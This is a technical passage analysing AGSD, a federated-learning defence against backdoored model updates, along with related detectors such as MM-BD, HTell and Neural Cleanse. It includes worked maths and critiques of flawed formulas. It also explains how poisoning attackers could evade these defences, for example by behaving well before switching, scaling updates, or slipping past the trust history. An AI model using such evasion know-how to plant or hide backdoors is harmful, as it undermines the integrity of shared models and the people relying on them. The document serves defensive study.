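Ali and colleagues infer both properties from one experiment. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on clean and poisoned versions of GTSRB, perturbed 500 random GTSRB images with FGSM, and recorded the classifiers' predictions at different epochs (passes through the training data). They plotted the confidence and the standard deviation of the predicted classes, which is small when the predictions fall in few classes.

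The backdoored classifiers had less spread in their answers and higher confidence than the clean one. Both effects grew with the strength of the attack, and the same trends appeared with CIFAR-10 photographs in place of traffic signs. Ali and colleagues do not say how large the gaps are, so it is hard to judge how often a single clean model might look like a backdoored one. The classifiers in the experiment were also trained on whole datasets, whereas AGSD must evaluate updates after a short period of local training.

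### Two meanings of confidence

Let $f_j(x'_i)$ be the probability that a model gives to class $j$ on the perturbed image $x'_i$. The usual way to measure confidence on $n$ images is to take the highest probability for each image and average these. Call this the per-image confidence:

$$C_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j f_j(x'_i)$$

The alternative is to average the predictions first, class by class, and then take the largest entry. Call this the pooled confidence:

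$$C_{\text{pooled}} = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x'_i)$$

Ali and colleagues write that backdoored classifiers misclassify perturbed samples with higher confidence, a description that fits the per-image confidence. But their formulas for both this observation and AGSD define the pooled confidence.

The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a clean model gives 99% to its top class on every perturbed image, but its answers are spread evenly over ten classes. Each class then receives 0.99 on a tenth of the images and about 0.001 on the rest, so its average is

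$$0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.01}{9} = 0.10$$

Now suppose a backdoored model gives the target class a probability of 0.60 on every image. Its pooled confidence is also 0.60, six times the clean model's. If confidence were measured per image, the clean model would look overconfident instead, at 0.99 against 0.60.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of images that a model puts in the class with the highest average. If this class gets an average probability of $a$ on those images and $b$ on the others, then

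$$C_{\text{pooled}} = qa + (1-q)b$$

The share $q$ measures adversarial bias. Suppose two ten-class models both give 95% to their top class on each image and divide the rest evenly. If one puts 12% of the images in the class it predicts most often and the other puts 40% there, their pooled confidences in that class are about 0.12 and 0.38, a difference due entirely to bias.

Overconfidence in AGSD's sense is therefore not independent of bias. When a stronger attack reduces the spread of the predicted classes and raises the pooled confidence, both changes may have the same cause, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. To show that backdoored models are overconfident in the ordinary sense, an experiment would have to compare per-image confidence or models with the same class shares. Any difference may also be small. The clean CIFAR-10 network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked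 with FGSM already gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so a backdoored network could exceed it by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The pooled confidence is still useful because it can detect a bias toward the target class that is too weak to change the predicted class. Suppose the model gives every perturbed image a 30% probability of being in the target class and a 40% probability of being in some other class, which varies from image to image. Counting predicted classes would not reveal the bias, since the target class never comes first, but the pooled confidence would be at least 0.30. It also works when the attacker has deliberately kept the backdoor's confidence low, provided that the moderate probabilities all go to the same class. The pooled confidence might therefore be better understood as a softer measure of bias than as a measure of confidence.

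### The largest margin a class can reach

There is separate evidence that backdoors inflate the target class's scores, from a method that uses neither perturbed photographs nor probabilities. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, work with the raw scores $g_c(x)$ that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. For each class $c$, they look for the input on which that class beats its closest competitor by the widest margin:

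$$r_c = \max_x \left[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\right]$$

The search is over all possible images. It starts from 30 images of random noise, changes the pixels step by step to increase the margin, and keeps the best result. It needs no data, but it needs the model's weights, which a federated server has.

Wang and colleagues expect $r_c$ to be much larger for the target class because the network overfits to the trigger, which is the same or nearly the same in every poisoned image. The ordinary features of a class vary more. Birds, for example, belong to different species and are photographed from different angles. Overfitting to the trigger raises the target class's score and lowers the others. They illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose target class was "deer". When they searched for an input with the highest possible "deer" score, the scores of the other classes were also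 much lower than in a clean classifier, although the search was not designed to lower them.

They also give a short argument for linear models. Suppose the score of class $c$ is $w_c^\top x$ and the model classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a clean image $x_s$ from class $s$, and add a trigger $v$ that moves it to the target class $t$. The two margins are

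$$(w_s - w_t)^\top x_s \geq \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)^\top (x_s + v) \geq \tau$$

Adding these gives $(w_t - w_s)^\top v \geq 2\tau$. The trigger has to cancel the image's original margin and then create a new one, so on its own it favours the target class by at least twice the normal minimum. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove that the target class has the largest margin, because $2\tau$ is only a lower bound for the target class, and another class could exceed it on an unusual input.

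A large margin is also different from high confidence. With $K$ classes, a margin of $m$ guarantees the top class a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}}$$

For ten classes, this is 94% at a margin of 5 and 99.96% at a margin of 10. A margin of 50 would look almost the same as a margin of 10. The difference that Wang and colleagues measure can therefore disappear when a model converts its scores to the probabilities that AGSD uses. Their search can also end at an image unlike any photograph, while AGSD only makes small changes to real ones. A backdoored model could have an enormous margin on an image far from the held-out set and still behave normally on images close to it.

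### From margins to a detection rule

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Wang and colleagues set aside the largest of the $K$ margins, $r_{\max}$, and fit a distribution $H_0$ to the others, for example a Gamma distribution. They then calculate

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The value $p$ is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ draws from the fitted distribution is at least $r_{\max}$. If $p$ is below 0.05, the method reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the largest margin as the backdoor's target.

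On CIFAR-10, with 30 models for each of ten attacks, the method detected between 77% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of 30 clean ones. The false alarms occur partly because there are only nine margins to fit the distribution to. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced the false alarm rate from 11.3% to zero and the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. On CIFAR-100, which provides 99 margins, the method flagged none of the 30 clean models.

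The method would be slow in federated training. It took about 37 seconds per GTSRB model on one graphics card, so ten updates in each of 500 rounds would take about 51 hours. AGSD needs only one set of perturbations per round.

### Weaker results in later tests

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom also worked on the original paper, ran a harder test in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD's detection accuracy was 82% for a BadNets backdoor with 0.1% poisoned data and 90% for WaNet, but it never detected BPP, the backdoor that reduces the number of colours. When the attacks affected only one source class, accuracy was 66% for BadNets and zero for WaNet.

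In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with MM-BD on a larger collection of models with more architectures. It detected 35.1% of 1,350 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of 232 clean ones, even though they had retuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. The table compares the three sets of results, all of which count a detection only if the method also identifies the right target class.

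| Dataset | Test | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 77–100%, by attack | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues, all source classes | 0–100%, by attack | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yu and colleagues | 32% overall | 26% |
| GTSRB | Wang and colleagues | 73–100%, by attack | 10% |
| GTSRB | Yang and colleagues, all source classes | 10–100%, by attack | 24% |
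| GTSRB | Yu and colleagues | 40% overall | 15% |

Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data by default, compared with 1% to 4% in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, so low poisoning rates can't explain their results. More poisoning should make the overfitting worse and the margin larger. But in one of their tests on ResNet-18, detections fell from 5 of 16 models at 1% poisoning to 1 of 16 at 10%. On the larger ResNet-34, they rose from 1 to 6. The two groups also trained with different optimisers, which may matter because the statistic depends on how far training pushes the scores apart, but neither group tested this.

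A contest result falls between these. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) report that MM-BD was about 60% accurate on a set of models with varied and stealthy triggers. They reached 78%, which placed second in the contest's backdoor-detection task, by starting from real images instead of noise and optimising the network's activations after an early layer. They scored each class by the highest confidence it could reach, with a penalty for activating other classes.

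Yang and colleagues attribute both the misses and the false alarms to some classes having such distinctive features that they reach extreme margins even in a clean model, so a weak trigger does not stand out against them. Their remedy penalises the search for using features that clean images of the class also have. In a linear model, this removes everything an ordinary class could use to raise its score and leaves only the trigger's contribution for the target class. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 66% to 96% for single-source BadNets, and from zero to 36% for BPP with all source classes. Unlike the original method, the penalised version needs data. It uses ten clean images per class, or 430 in total for GTSRB, while AGSD uses 50 in total by default.

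### Pooled confidence on random features

The best recent results come from HTell, in which Yu and colleagues apply the same calculation as AGSD's pooled confidence to different inputs. They feed random vectors directly into the network's head, the last layers that turn features into a class, and average the predicted probabilities for each class. They classify a model as backdoored if the largest average exceeds a threshold. For one architecture, they replace the average with the root of the summed squares, which gives more weight to a class that a few vectors activate very strongly.

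HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, in about 13 milliseconds per model. This is good evidence that a backdoor can make the average prediction lean towards the target class even on meaningless inputs. It doesn't show that backdoored models are more confident on each input, because the average reflects both confidence and bias. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate set of 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to calibrate the thresholds. A federated server would need a similar set for its own architecture, and it would be testing updates after a single round rather than fully trained models.

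A companion paper looks for the origin of this lean in the weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, split the score of a triggered image into a part from the original image and a part from the trigger. Let $h$ be the image's features in the last layer, $\delta$ the change that the trigger makes to them, and $b_c$ a constant that the model adds to the score of class $c$. For the backdoor to work, the target class has to beat every other class $j$ by some margin $\Delta$:

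$$(w_t - w_j)^\top h + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) \geq \Delta$$

Training can satisfy this by aligning $w_t$ with $\delta$ or by raising $b_t$. In their CIFAR-10 models, several architectures had unusually large target-class weights, while a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor had an unusually large $b_t$ instead. The difference could matter for AGSD because a higher $b_t$ raises the target class's score on every image, including perturbed ones. Larger weights along $\delta$ raise it only if the perturbation produces similar features, which it may not.

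### Honest causes of high confidence

People usually call a model overconfident when its average confidence on ordinary inputs exceeds its accuracy, for instance when it is 99% confident but only 93% of its answers are correct. Clean models can be miscalibrated in this way too. Adversarial overconfidence compares the confidence of two models on the same perturbed images. Most of their answers on these images are wrong, so high confidence is unjustified for either model, and only the difference between them could indicate a backdoor. Ali and colleagues do not report confidence on unperturbed images, so their experiment can't rule out that the backdoored classifiers were more confident in general.

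Overfitting is one benign cause of such a difference. In AGSD's experiments, 100 clients share the training set, which leaves about 390 images per client on GTSRB. A network can soon learn to classify so few images correctly, and further training then mostly increases the gaps between its scores. If all scores are multiplied by an increasingly large factor, for example, the predicted classes stay the same but the per-image confidence approaches 1. The pooled confidence approaches only the share of images in the most commonly predicted class, which is about 0.10 for an unbiased ten-class model. Because AGSD's measure includes bias, an honest client that overfits without favouring a class should not look suspicious.

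*ConfGuard* (2025) uses a language model's confidence to detect backdoored inputs, so it could raise false alarms on text the model has memorised. In a test on 2,000 training examples, the false alarm rate stayed low. The test covered memorised inputs to one trained model, not clients that overfit to different small datasets.

Class imbalance is a more serious problem for the pooled confidence, because it can cause both bias and high confidence. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 images of every class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. When they poisoned a dataset but kept 4,000 images in every class, MM-BD still detected the backdoor ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-7}$), so a backdoor can inflate the margin without any imbalance.

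In AGSD's default setting, poisoning also creates a large class imbalance. A CIFAR-10 client has about 500 images. If it relabels a random quarter of them as the target class, it ends up with about 160 images in that class and fewer than 40 in each of the others. An honest client with a third of its images in one class would have nearly the same mix of labels, so comparing the two clients would show how much of the pooled confidence comes from the backdoor.

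## The trust index and how it is computed

AGSD combines the spread and the confidence of an update's predictions into one number, the trust index. In each round, the server provisionally averages all updates, sorts them into two clusters, and keeps the cluster with the higher average trust index. It then drops any client in that cluster with a poor record from earlier rounds. Because the server chooses between whole clusters, one misleading score matters less than it would if the server judged each update separately.

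Some of Ali and colleagues' formulas for these steps are inconsistent with each other, and some would break the defence if implemented as printed.

### Rescaling and averaging

Let $\delta_i = f_{t,i} - f_{t-1}$ be the change that client $i$ made to the global model in round $t$. The server gives all $c$ changes the same length, the median of their original lengths:

$$\delta_i^{(s)} = \delta_i \cdot \frac{\text{median}_k\, \|\delta_k\|}{\|\delta_i\|}$$

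Adding their average $\bar\delta$ to the old model gives the preliminary aggregate:

$$\tilde f_t = f_{t-1} + \bar\delta, \qquad \bar\delta = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \delta_i^{(s)}$$

Multiplying an update by ten gains an attacker nothing at this stage, because the rescaling cancels it. If most clients are attackers, they can shift the median, but this changes the length of every update equally, so it gives no client more weight than another.

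The server has not rejected any updates yet, so the preliminary aggregate contains part of any backdoor the malicious clients sent. AGSD uses this later, because perturbations computed on a partly backdoored model should tend to push inputs towards the target class.

### Sorting the updates into two clusters

To compare two updates, the server adds two cosine similarities:

$$s_{ij} = \cos\left(\delta_i^{(s)}, \delta_j^{(s)}\right) + \cos\left(\delta_i^{(s)} - \bar\delta,\; \delta_j^{(s)} - \bar\delta\right)$$

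A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of -1 means that they point in opposite directions. The left term measures directions from the old model, as earlier defences do. Ali and colleagues added the right term, which measures directions from the preliminary aggregate, because attackers can train backdoored updates to stay close to clean ones.

A simplified case shows why it helps. Suppose every update has a shared part of length 1, which improves the main task, and a part of length 0.2 at right angles to it, which points one way in clean updates and the opposite way in backdoored ones. Seen from the old model, a clean and a backdoored update have a cosine of

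$$\frac{1 - 0.04}{1 + 0.04} \approx 0.92$$

and look much alike. Subtracting the average removes the shared part, and the cosine drops to -1. Real updates also differ for harmless reasons, such as which images each client happens to hold, so the separation will be less clean than this.

Spectral clustering then treats the updates as nodes in a network, with $s_{ij}$ as the strength of each link, and looks for a division that cuts as little similarity as possible. By default it produces two clusters. Even if all ten sampled clients are honest, the server discards one cluster, so AGSD loses some useful training.

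### The loss behind the perturbations

The clustering doesn't show which cluster is the clean one. To find out, the server perturbs its held-out images, 50 by default, with one FGSM step on the preliminary aggregate. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities that the aggregate gives for perturbed image $i$, and $\bar p$ their average over the $n$ images. With the second term written as a distance, the server tries to minimise

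$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-J(p_i, y_i) + \|p_i - \bar p\|\Big]$$

The term $-J$ is the usual untargeted objective, which rewards any misclassification. It requires the image's true label $y_i$, which complicates using images from an unrelated dataset. The distance $\|p_i - \bar p\|$ is small when the model gives all images the same answer. Ali and colleagues added it because a backdoor also makes a model give the same answer to different images. They therefore expect the combined loss to work especially well on backdoored updates.

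The worry is that this distance term could make clean models concentrate their answers too. Clean networks can do this. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues searched for a single small perturbation that changes a network's answer on most images. GoogLeNet mostly assigned the perturbed images to a few "dominant labels" out of its 1,000 classes, although the search had no target class. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

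Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, tested shared perturbations on nine normally trained ImageNet networks. Depending on the network, one perturbation put between 35% and 93% of images in a single class, with 51% for ResNet-50. This happened even though their loss only pushes each image's features away from their original values and does not reward sending images to the same class. When they targeted ten randomly chosen classes of a VGG-16 network, one at a time, 73% to 84% of images went to the target class. A perturbation computed from only 32 images changed ResNet-50's prediction on 93% of the validation set.

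These perturbations took many optimisation steps, though, while AGSD takes only one, and this probably makes the distance term much weaker than it looks. Replace the distance by half its square to keep the algebra simple, and take an image of class $y$ that the aggregate classifies correctly with high confidence. The pull of the combined loss on the raw score $z_j$ of a wrong class is then

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\left[-J + \tfrac{1}{2}\|p - \bar p\|^2\right] \approx p_j\left(2 + \bar p_j - \bar p_y\right)$$

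where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ on this image. Without the distance term, the pull is $p_j$. On unperturbed images, $\bar p$ roughly equals the mix of classes in the held-out set. If that mix is even, the bracket equals 2 for every wrong class, so the distance term only doubles the pull. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling has no effect. Even if one class already had 30% of the average prediction and the other nine shared the rest evenly, its pull would increase by only about 11%.

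With repeated steps, $\bar p_j$ would grow as more images drifted into one class, and it would pull the other images toward that class in clean models as well as backdoored ones. A server that replaced FGSM with PGD to get stronger perturbations might therefore see more concentration in clean updates. The $\bar p_j$ term could also matter more for unrelated images, because the aggregated model's predictions on them may favor some classes even before any perturbation.

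AGSD only compares updates from the same round, so concentration in clean updates would not necessarily cause false alarms. If every update sent the images to the same class, the scores would move closer together and the server could no longer tell the clusters apart. Ali and colleagues do not report a run without the distance term, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### One set of perturbed images for all updates

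Ali and colleagues say they use the aggregate to perturb the images because it takes one gradient computation, while perturbing them separately for each of ten updates would take ten. Using the aggregate also means that every update is tested on the same images, so any difference in the outputs comes from the updates. A malicious client also has little control over its own test, because even if it trained its update to have misleading gradients, the other nine updates would still contribute most of the aggregate.

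The shortcut requires perturbations to transfer from the aggregate to single updates (premise 5). Experiments on federated models suggest that they usually do. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) took CIFAR-10 images that two models both classified correctly and perturbed them with ten PGD steps until one model was fooled. For two federated ResNet-50 models, 99.8% of these images also fooled the other model. For a small convolutional network, the figure was 76%. When the perturbations came from a centrally trained ResNet-50, only 72% fooled the federated ResNet-50.

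Whether images perturbed on one model also fool another seems to depend most on how similar the two models are. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), 40 clients with different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes trained in three ways, and each client then attacked the others with images perturbed on its own model. When the clients shared one averaged model, its accuracy on these images was zero. With a personalised method, which lets the clients' models differ, accuracy was 76% on ordinary images and 13% on perturbed ones. When clients trained alone, accuracy was 38% on ordinary images and 33% on perturbed ones, so the perturbations hardly transferred. These last two figures come from different clients' images, however. The models trained alone also had the least aligned gradients and the decision boundaries that were furthest apart.

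AGSD's updates should be closer to the favourable end, because all clients start the round from the same weights and train only briefly. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, make the link to distance explicit. They assume that the loss changes at most $\iota$ times as fast as the weights. For a perturbed image $x'$ and two models with weights $w_A$ and $w_V$, this gives

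$$\left|J(w_A, x', y) - J(w_V, x', y)\right| \leq \iota\,\|w_A - w_V\|$$

AGSD rescales every update to the median length $m$, so each client's model lies $m$ from the old model, and the aggregate lies at most $m$ from it. Each client's model is therefore within $2m$ of the aggregate, and the loss gap is at most $2\iota m$. This bound may be very loose for a deep network, where $\iota$ can be large. Xiong and colleagues also argue that two clients' models are further apart when their class mixes differ more, so transfer should be less reliable with non-IID data.

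All three papers measure whether a perturbed image still causes an error on the other model. They don't measure which wrong class that model predicts, which is where AGSD needs clean and backdoored updates to differ.

### Rounds with few attackers

The other difficulty is that the aggregate contains only as much of the backdoor as that round's malicious clients contribute. If 45 of the 100 clients are malicious, a draw of ten includes two or fewer malicious clients in about 9% of rounds. If only 10 of the 100 are malicious, as in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the draw includes exactly one malicious client in 41% of rounds, and in those rounds the backdoored update makes up a tenth of the aggregate. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of dilution is one reason federated models are more robust than centralised ones.

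The aggregate contains so little of the backdoor that its gradients may not point towards the target class at all. The perturbed images would then move towards whichever class is easiest to reach in a nearly clean model. AGSD could still catch the lone attacker, but only if the attacker's update assigns images to the target class when they are perturbed away from their own class in some unrelated direction. This is a stronger condition than premise 2, which only requires that a perturbation computed on the backdoored model itself follow the shortcut.

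If a backdoor from earlier rounds is already in the global model, the perturbations should lead to the target class regardless of the draw, but clean updates might then also assign the images to that class (premise 4).

### Measuring the spread

Each update $i$ now classifies the perturbed images. The server writes every answer as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for each of the others, and computes the standard deviation for each class across the images. If the update puts a share $p_{ij}$ of the images in class $j$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$. The printed formula does not specify how to combine the $K$ classes, but averaging is the natural choice:

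$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$$

A single standard deviation over all the zeros and ones would be the same for every model, because every one-hot vector contains exactly one 1.

For ten classes, the spread is 0.30 if the answers are even and 0 if they all fall in one class. It falls slowly at first as the answers concentrate in one class. An update that puts 40% of the images in one class and divides the rest evenly has a spread of 0.27, and at 80% the spread is 0.17. The bias that Mu and colleagues found in their WaNet networks, just over 40%, would therefore barely lower the spread. On GTSRB, with 43 classes, perfectly even answers give a spread of only 0.15, so the spreads of clean and backdoored updates can differ less.

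The other component, the pooled confidence $\eta_i$, changes more. It rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when a ten-class model with nearly 100% confidence in each prediction assigns 40% of the images to one class.

### The trust index

AGSD passes both quantities through a softmax over the clients in the round:

$$\text{softmax}_i(\sigma) = \frac{e^{\sigma_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{c} e^{\sigma_k}}$$

The trust indices add up to 1, so their average across $c$ clients is $1/c$. Ali and colleagues describe them as probabilities that each update is benign, but the method does not calibrate them to actual attack frequencies. Spreads between 0 and 0.30 also produce similar indices, which differ by at most a factor of $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$.

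The trust index rewards a large spread and penalises high confidence:

$$\gamma_i = \text{softmax}_i(\sigma) - e^{-W}\,\text{softmax}_i(\eta)$$

The weight $e^{-W}$ depends on the spreads in the round. Writing $s_i$ for $\text{softmax}_i(\sigma)$,

$$W = \frac{\max s - \min s}{\text{mean}\, s - \min s}$$

Take a round with five clean updates, each with a spread of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.10, and five backdoored ones with a spread of 0 and a confidence of 0.90. The softmax of the spreads is 0.1149 for clean updates and 0.0851 for backdoored ones, and the mean is 0.1. This gives

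$$W = \frac{0.1149 - 0.0851}{0.1 - 0.0851} = 2, \qquad e^{-W} \approx 0.135$$

The softmax of the confidences is 0.0620 for clean updates and 0.1380 for backdoored ones. The trust indices are therefore

$$\gamma_{\text{clean}} = 0.1149 - 0.135 \times 0.0620 \approx 0.106$$

$$\gamma_{\text{backdoored}} = 0.0851 - 0.135 \times 0.1380 \approx 0.066$$

If the clustering has separated clean clients from backdoored ones, the server keeps the clean group regardless of how many clients it contains. This is AGSD's main advantage over defences that keep the largest cluster.

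Ali and colleagues explain the weight $W$ as a way to rely more on confidence when spreads are uninformative. They write that $W$ is close to 0 when all spreads are roughly equal, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The maximum is never below the mean, so $W$ is at least 1 whenever it is defined. When the spreads are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Code often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent this. $W$ would then be 0 for equal spreads, but it would jump to at least 1 once the differences were much larger than the constant.

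When the spread takes only two values in a round, $W$ equals $c$ divided by the number of updates with the larger value. The gap between the two values cancels out, so the weight depends on how many updates look clean, not on how clearly they differ from the rest. The table repeats the calculation for three mixes of ten updates, with the same spreads and confidences as before.

| Backdoored updates | $W$ | $e^{-W}$ | Trust index, clean | Trust index, backdoored |
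|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.329 | 0.073 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.066 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.130 | 0.097 |

Confidence has the most influence when there is one attacker and almost none when there are nine. The lone attacker's very low index is somewhat optimistic, because it is calculated as if the attacker's update responds fully to perturbations from an aggregate containing only a tenth of its backdoor.

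The flawed weight may do little harm in practice. When spreads are nearly equal, their softmax values are too, so confidence can determine the result even with a small weight. If the five attackers in the worked round put only 40% of the images in the target class, with spreads of 0.27 and confidences of 0.40, the total gap between the groups falls from 0.040 in the original example to 0.007. The spreads contribute about 0.003 of this and the confidences about 0.004. The server would still choose the right cluster in this idealised round, but ordinary variation between updates might easily exceed 0.007.

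### The trust history

Clustering sometimes puts a backdoored update among the clean ones. AGSD therefore keeps a running total $\phi_i$ for each client, the trust history, and only lets clients in the selected cluster contribute if their total is above zero. After each round, it changes the totals of the sampled clients:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i + \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max \gamma} & \text{if the server selected the client's cluster} \\[2ex] \phi_i - \left(1 - \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max \gamma}\right) & \text{if the server rejected it} \end{cases}$$

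In the worked round, each clean client gains 1 and each backdoored client loses $1 - 0.066/0.106 \approx 0.38$. Honest clients in the rejected cluster should lose very little, because their trust indices are close to the maximum. AGSD thus avoids penalizing them in rounds without attackers, although it still discards their updates.

The same rule determines how often an attacker can slip through before its history turns positive. Let $r$ be the ratio $\gamma_i/\max\gamma$ for the attacker, and $q$ the share of its rounds in which it lands in the selected cluster. Its average change per round is

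$$q\,r - (1-q)(1-r) = q + r - 1$$

This is positive when $q$ exceeds $1-r$. With the numbers from the worked round, the attacker has to be in the selected cluster more than 38% of the time. For the attackers with a 40% bias, $r$ is about 0.93, so a little over 7% is enough. The history is a strong safeguard against backdoors with an obvious signal, but those are also the backdoors the trust index catches most easily.

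Ali and colleagues plot both quantities for a run on GTSRB with a visible trigger. Clean updates had a clearly higher average trust index for most of the run, and the attackers' histories fell. But the order reversed for several rounds around round 80. The server selected the wrong cluster, and the attackers' histories rose while those of the clean clients fell. No backdoored update got into the global model, because the attackers' totals were still negative, but the clean updates were also kept out because they were in the rejected cluster.

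A longer reversal could have changed the outcome. With 43 classes, five attackers with the strongest possible signal each lose only about 0.26 when the server rejects them. A client participates in one round out of ten on average, so an attacker that started from zero would have a total of about -2.1 after 80 rounds. Three rounds in the wrongly selected cluster would make that total positive.

The history also offers little protection against a client that behaves well at first. In another GTSRB run, the malicious clients sent clean updates for 30 rounds, then switched to backdoored ones. AGSD's trust index fell as soon as they switched, and their histories started to decline. But a client selected three times in those 30 rounds can have a total of about 3. If it loses 0.26 per rejection, it would need around 12 more selections, or 120 rounds, to fall below zero. Until then, only the clustering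 and the trust index can keep its updates out of the global model.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The algorithm listing in the appendix differs from the main text in several places. The most important difference is a missing minus sign, which turns the weight $e^{-W}$ into $e^{W}$. In the worked round, the trust indices would then be about -0.34 for clean updates and -0.93 for backdoored ones. The server would still select the clean cluster, but the history rule would fail because it divides by the largest trust index, which would be negative. A rejected attacker would have a ratio of $-0.93/-0.34 \approx 2.7$ and gain about 1.7 points, more than the clean clients. The published plots show the attackers' histories falling, so the experiments probably used the minus sign.

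The main text uses "argmin" to pick both the selected and the rejected cluster, which would make them the same. The listing has "argmax", which matches the verbal description.

The two versions of the final average are harder to reconcile. The formula in the text shrinks each accepted model's full weights to the length of the shortest model in the cluster and adds them up. It then divides by the size of the whole cluster, including clients that the history filter removed. If the filter removed one of five clients, the new model would be the sum of four models divided by five, and its weights would be about 20% too small. The listing avoids this problem by averaging the accepted changes and adding them to the old model. But it doesn't rescale the changes, so a malicious client that got past both filters could still scale up its update.

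The listing also omits rescaling from the perturbation step, computing the perturbations on the plain average of the submitted models instead of the rescaled aggregate $\tilde f_t$ used in the text. One client could dominate a plain average by sending an update with an extremely large norm. If that update were meaningless, the perturbed images might no longer distinguish clean from backdoored updates. Ali and colleagues allow attackers to manipulate their weights freely, so this attack falls within their threat model.

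The listing also adds random noise to the average, and the paper partly attributes AGSD's resistance to attacks designed against it to this noisy averaging. The noise has a standard deviation $10^{-5}$ times that of the entries in each update, so it is unlikely to have any noticeable effect.

The listing includes running averages of earlier trust indices among its inputs but never uses them. Neither version gives the size $\epsilon$ of the FGSM step or a starting value for the trust history. If that starting value were zero, the algorithm as listed would reject every client in the first round, because it filters clients before it updates the totals. Each client would then have to be in a selected cluster once before it could contribute. Ali's home page links to the project's code, which is a better basis for reimplementing AGSD than the printed formulas.

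### Running time

A round with AGSD takes about as long as a round with the other defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but roughly five times as long on GTSRB. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the perturbations, which take longer to compute because GTSRB has larger images and more classes.

This can't easily account for a factor of five. The GTSRB images have about twice as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, and the extra classes only enlarge the network's last layer. One FGSM step on 50 images also takes little computation compared with training. Ten clients with about 390 images each process 3,900 images in a single pass through their data. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, perturbing the 50 images and running all ten updates on them should add around 6% to the computation for that training pass. The slowdown may therefore come from the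 implementation, in which case a more efficient version could remove most of it.

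## Other scores built on a model's response to perturbation

AGSD's trust index is one of several scores that use perturbations to find backdoors. The best-known alternative, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that the model assigns to images after an unusually small change. A later method, DL-TND, checks whether two differently computed perturbations have the same effect inside the network. Both examine one finished model at a time and need a threshold to decide whether it has a backdoor. DL-TND makes more mistakes when the backdoor is weak, which matters in federated learning because a backdoor can enter the shared model gradually.

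Two federated defences use perturbations to repair the model. DeTrigger identifies the backdoored updates and then removes the backdoor from them, while FedBAP doesn't try to identify them.

### The smallest change that reaches each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class (premise 1). If a trigger sends any image to that class, the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. The smallest change that sends any image to one of the other classes should be much larger.

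The method searches for this change one class at a time. A candidate has a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For class $c$, the search minimises

$$\sum_x J(f(x'), c) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $J$ is the loss for classifying the changed image as $c$, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class $c$.

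Unlike AGSD's perturbation, this one has to work unchanged on all images, aims at a chosen class, and can replace a few pixels completely instead of shifting every pixel slightly. Replacing pixels helps with bright patches, which Karayalçin and colleagues thought small per-pixel changes couldn't imitate.

The search gives each class a size $s_c$. To find outliers, Neural Cleanse compares each size with the median $\tilde s$:

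$$a_c = \frac{|s_c - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde s|}$$

It reports a backdoor if a class with a smaller-than-median size has $a_c > 2$. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The threshold of 2 therefore comes from statistics, so the server doesn't need a collection of known clean and backdoored models to set it.

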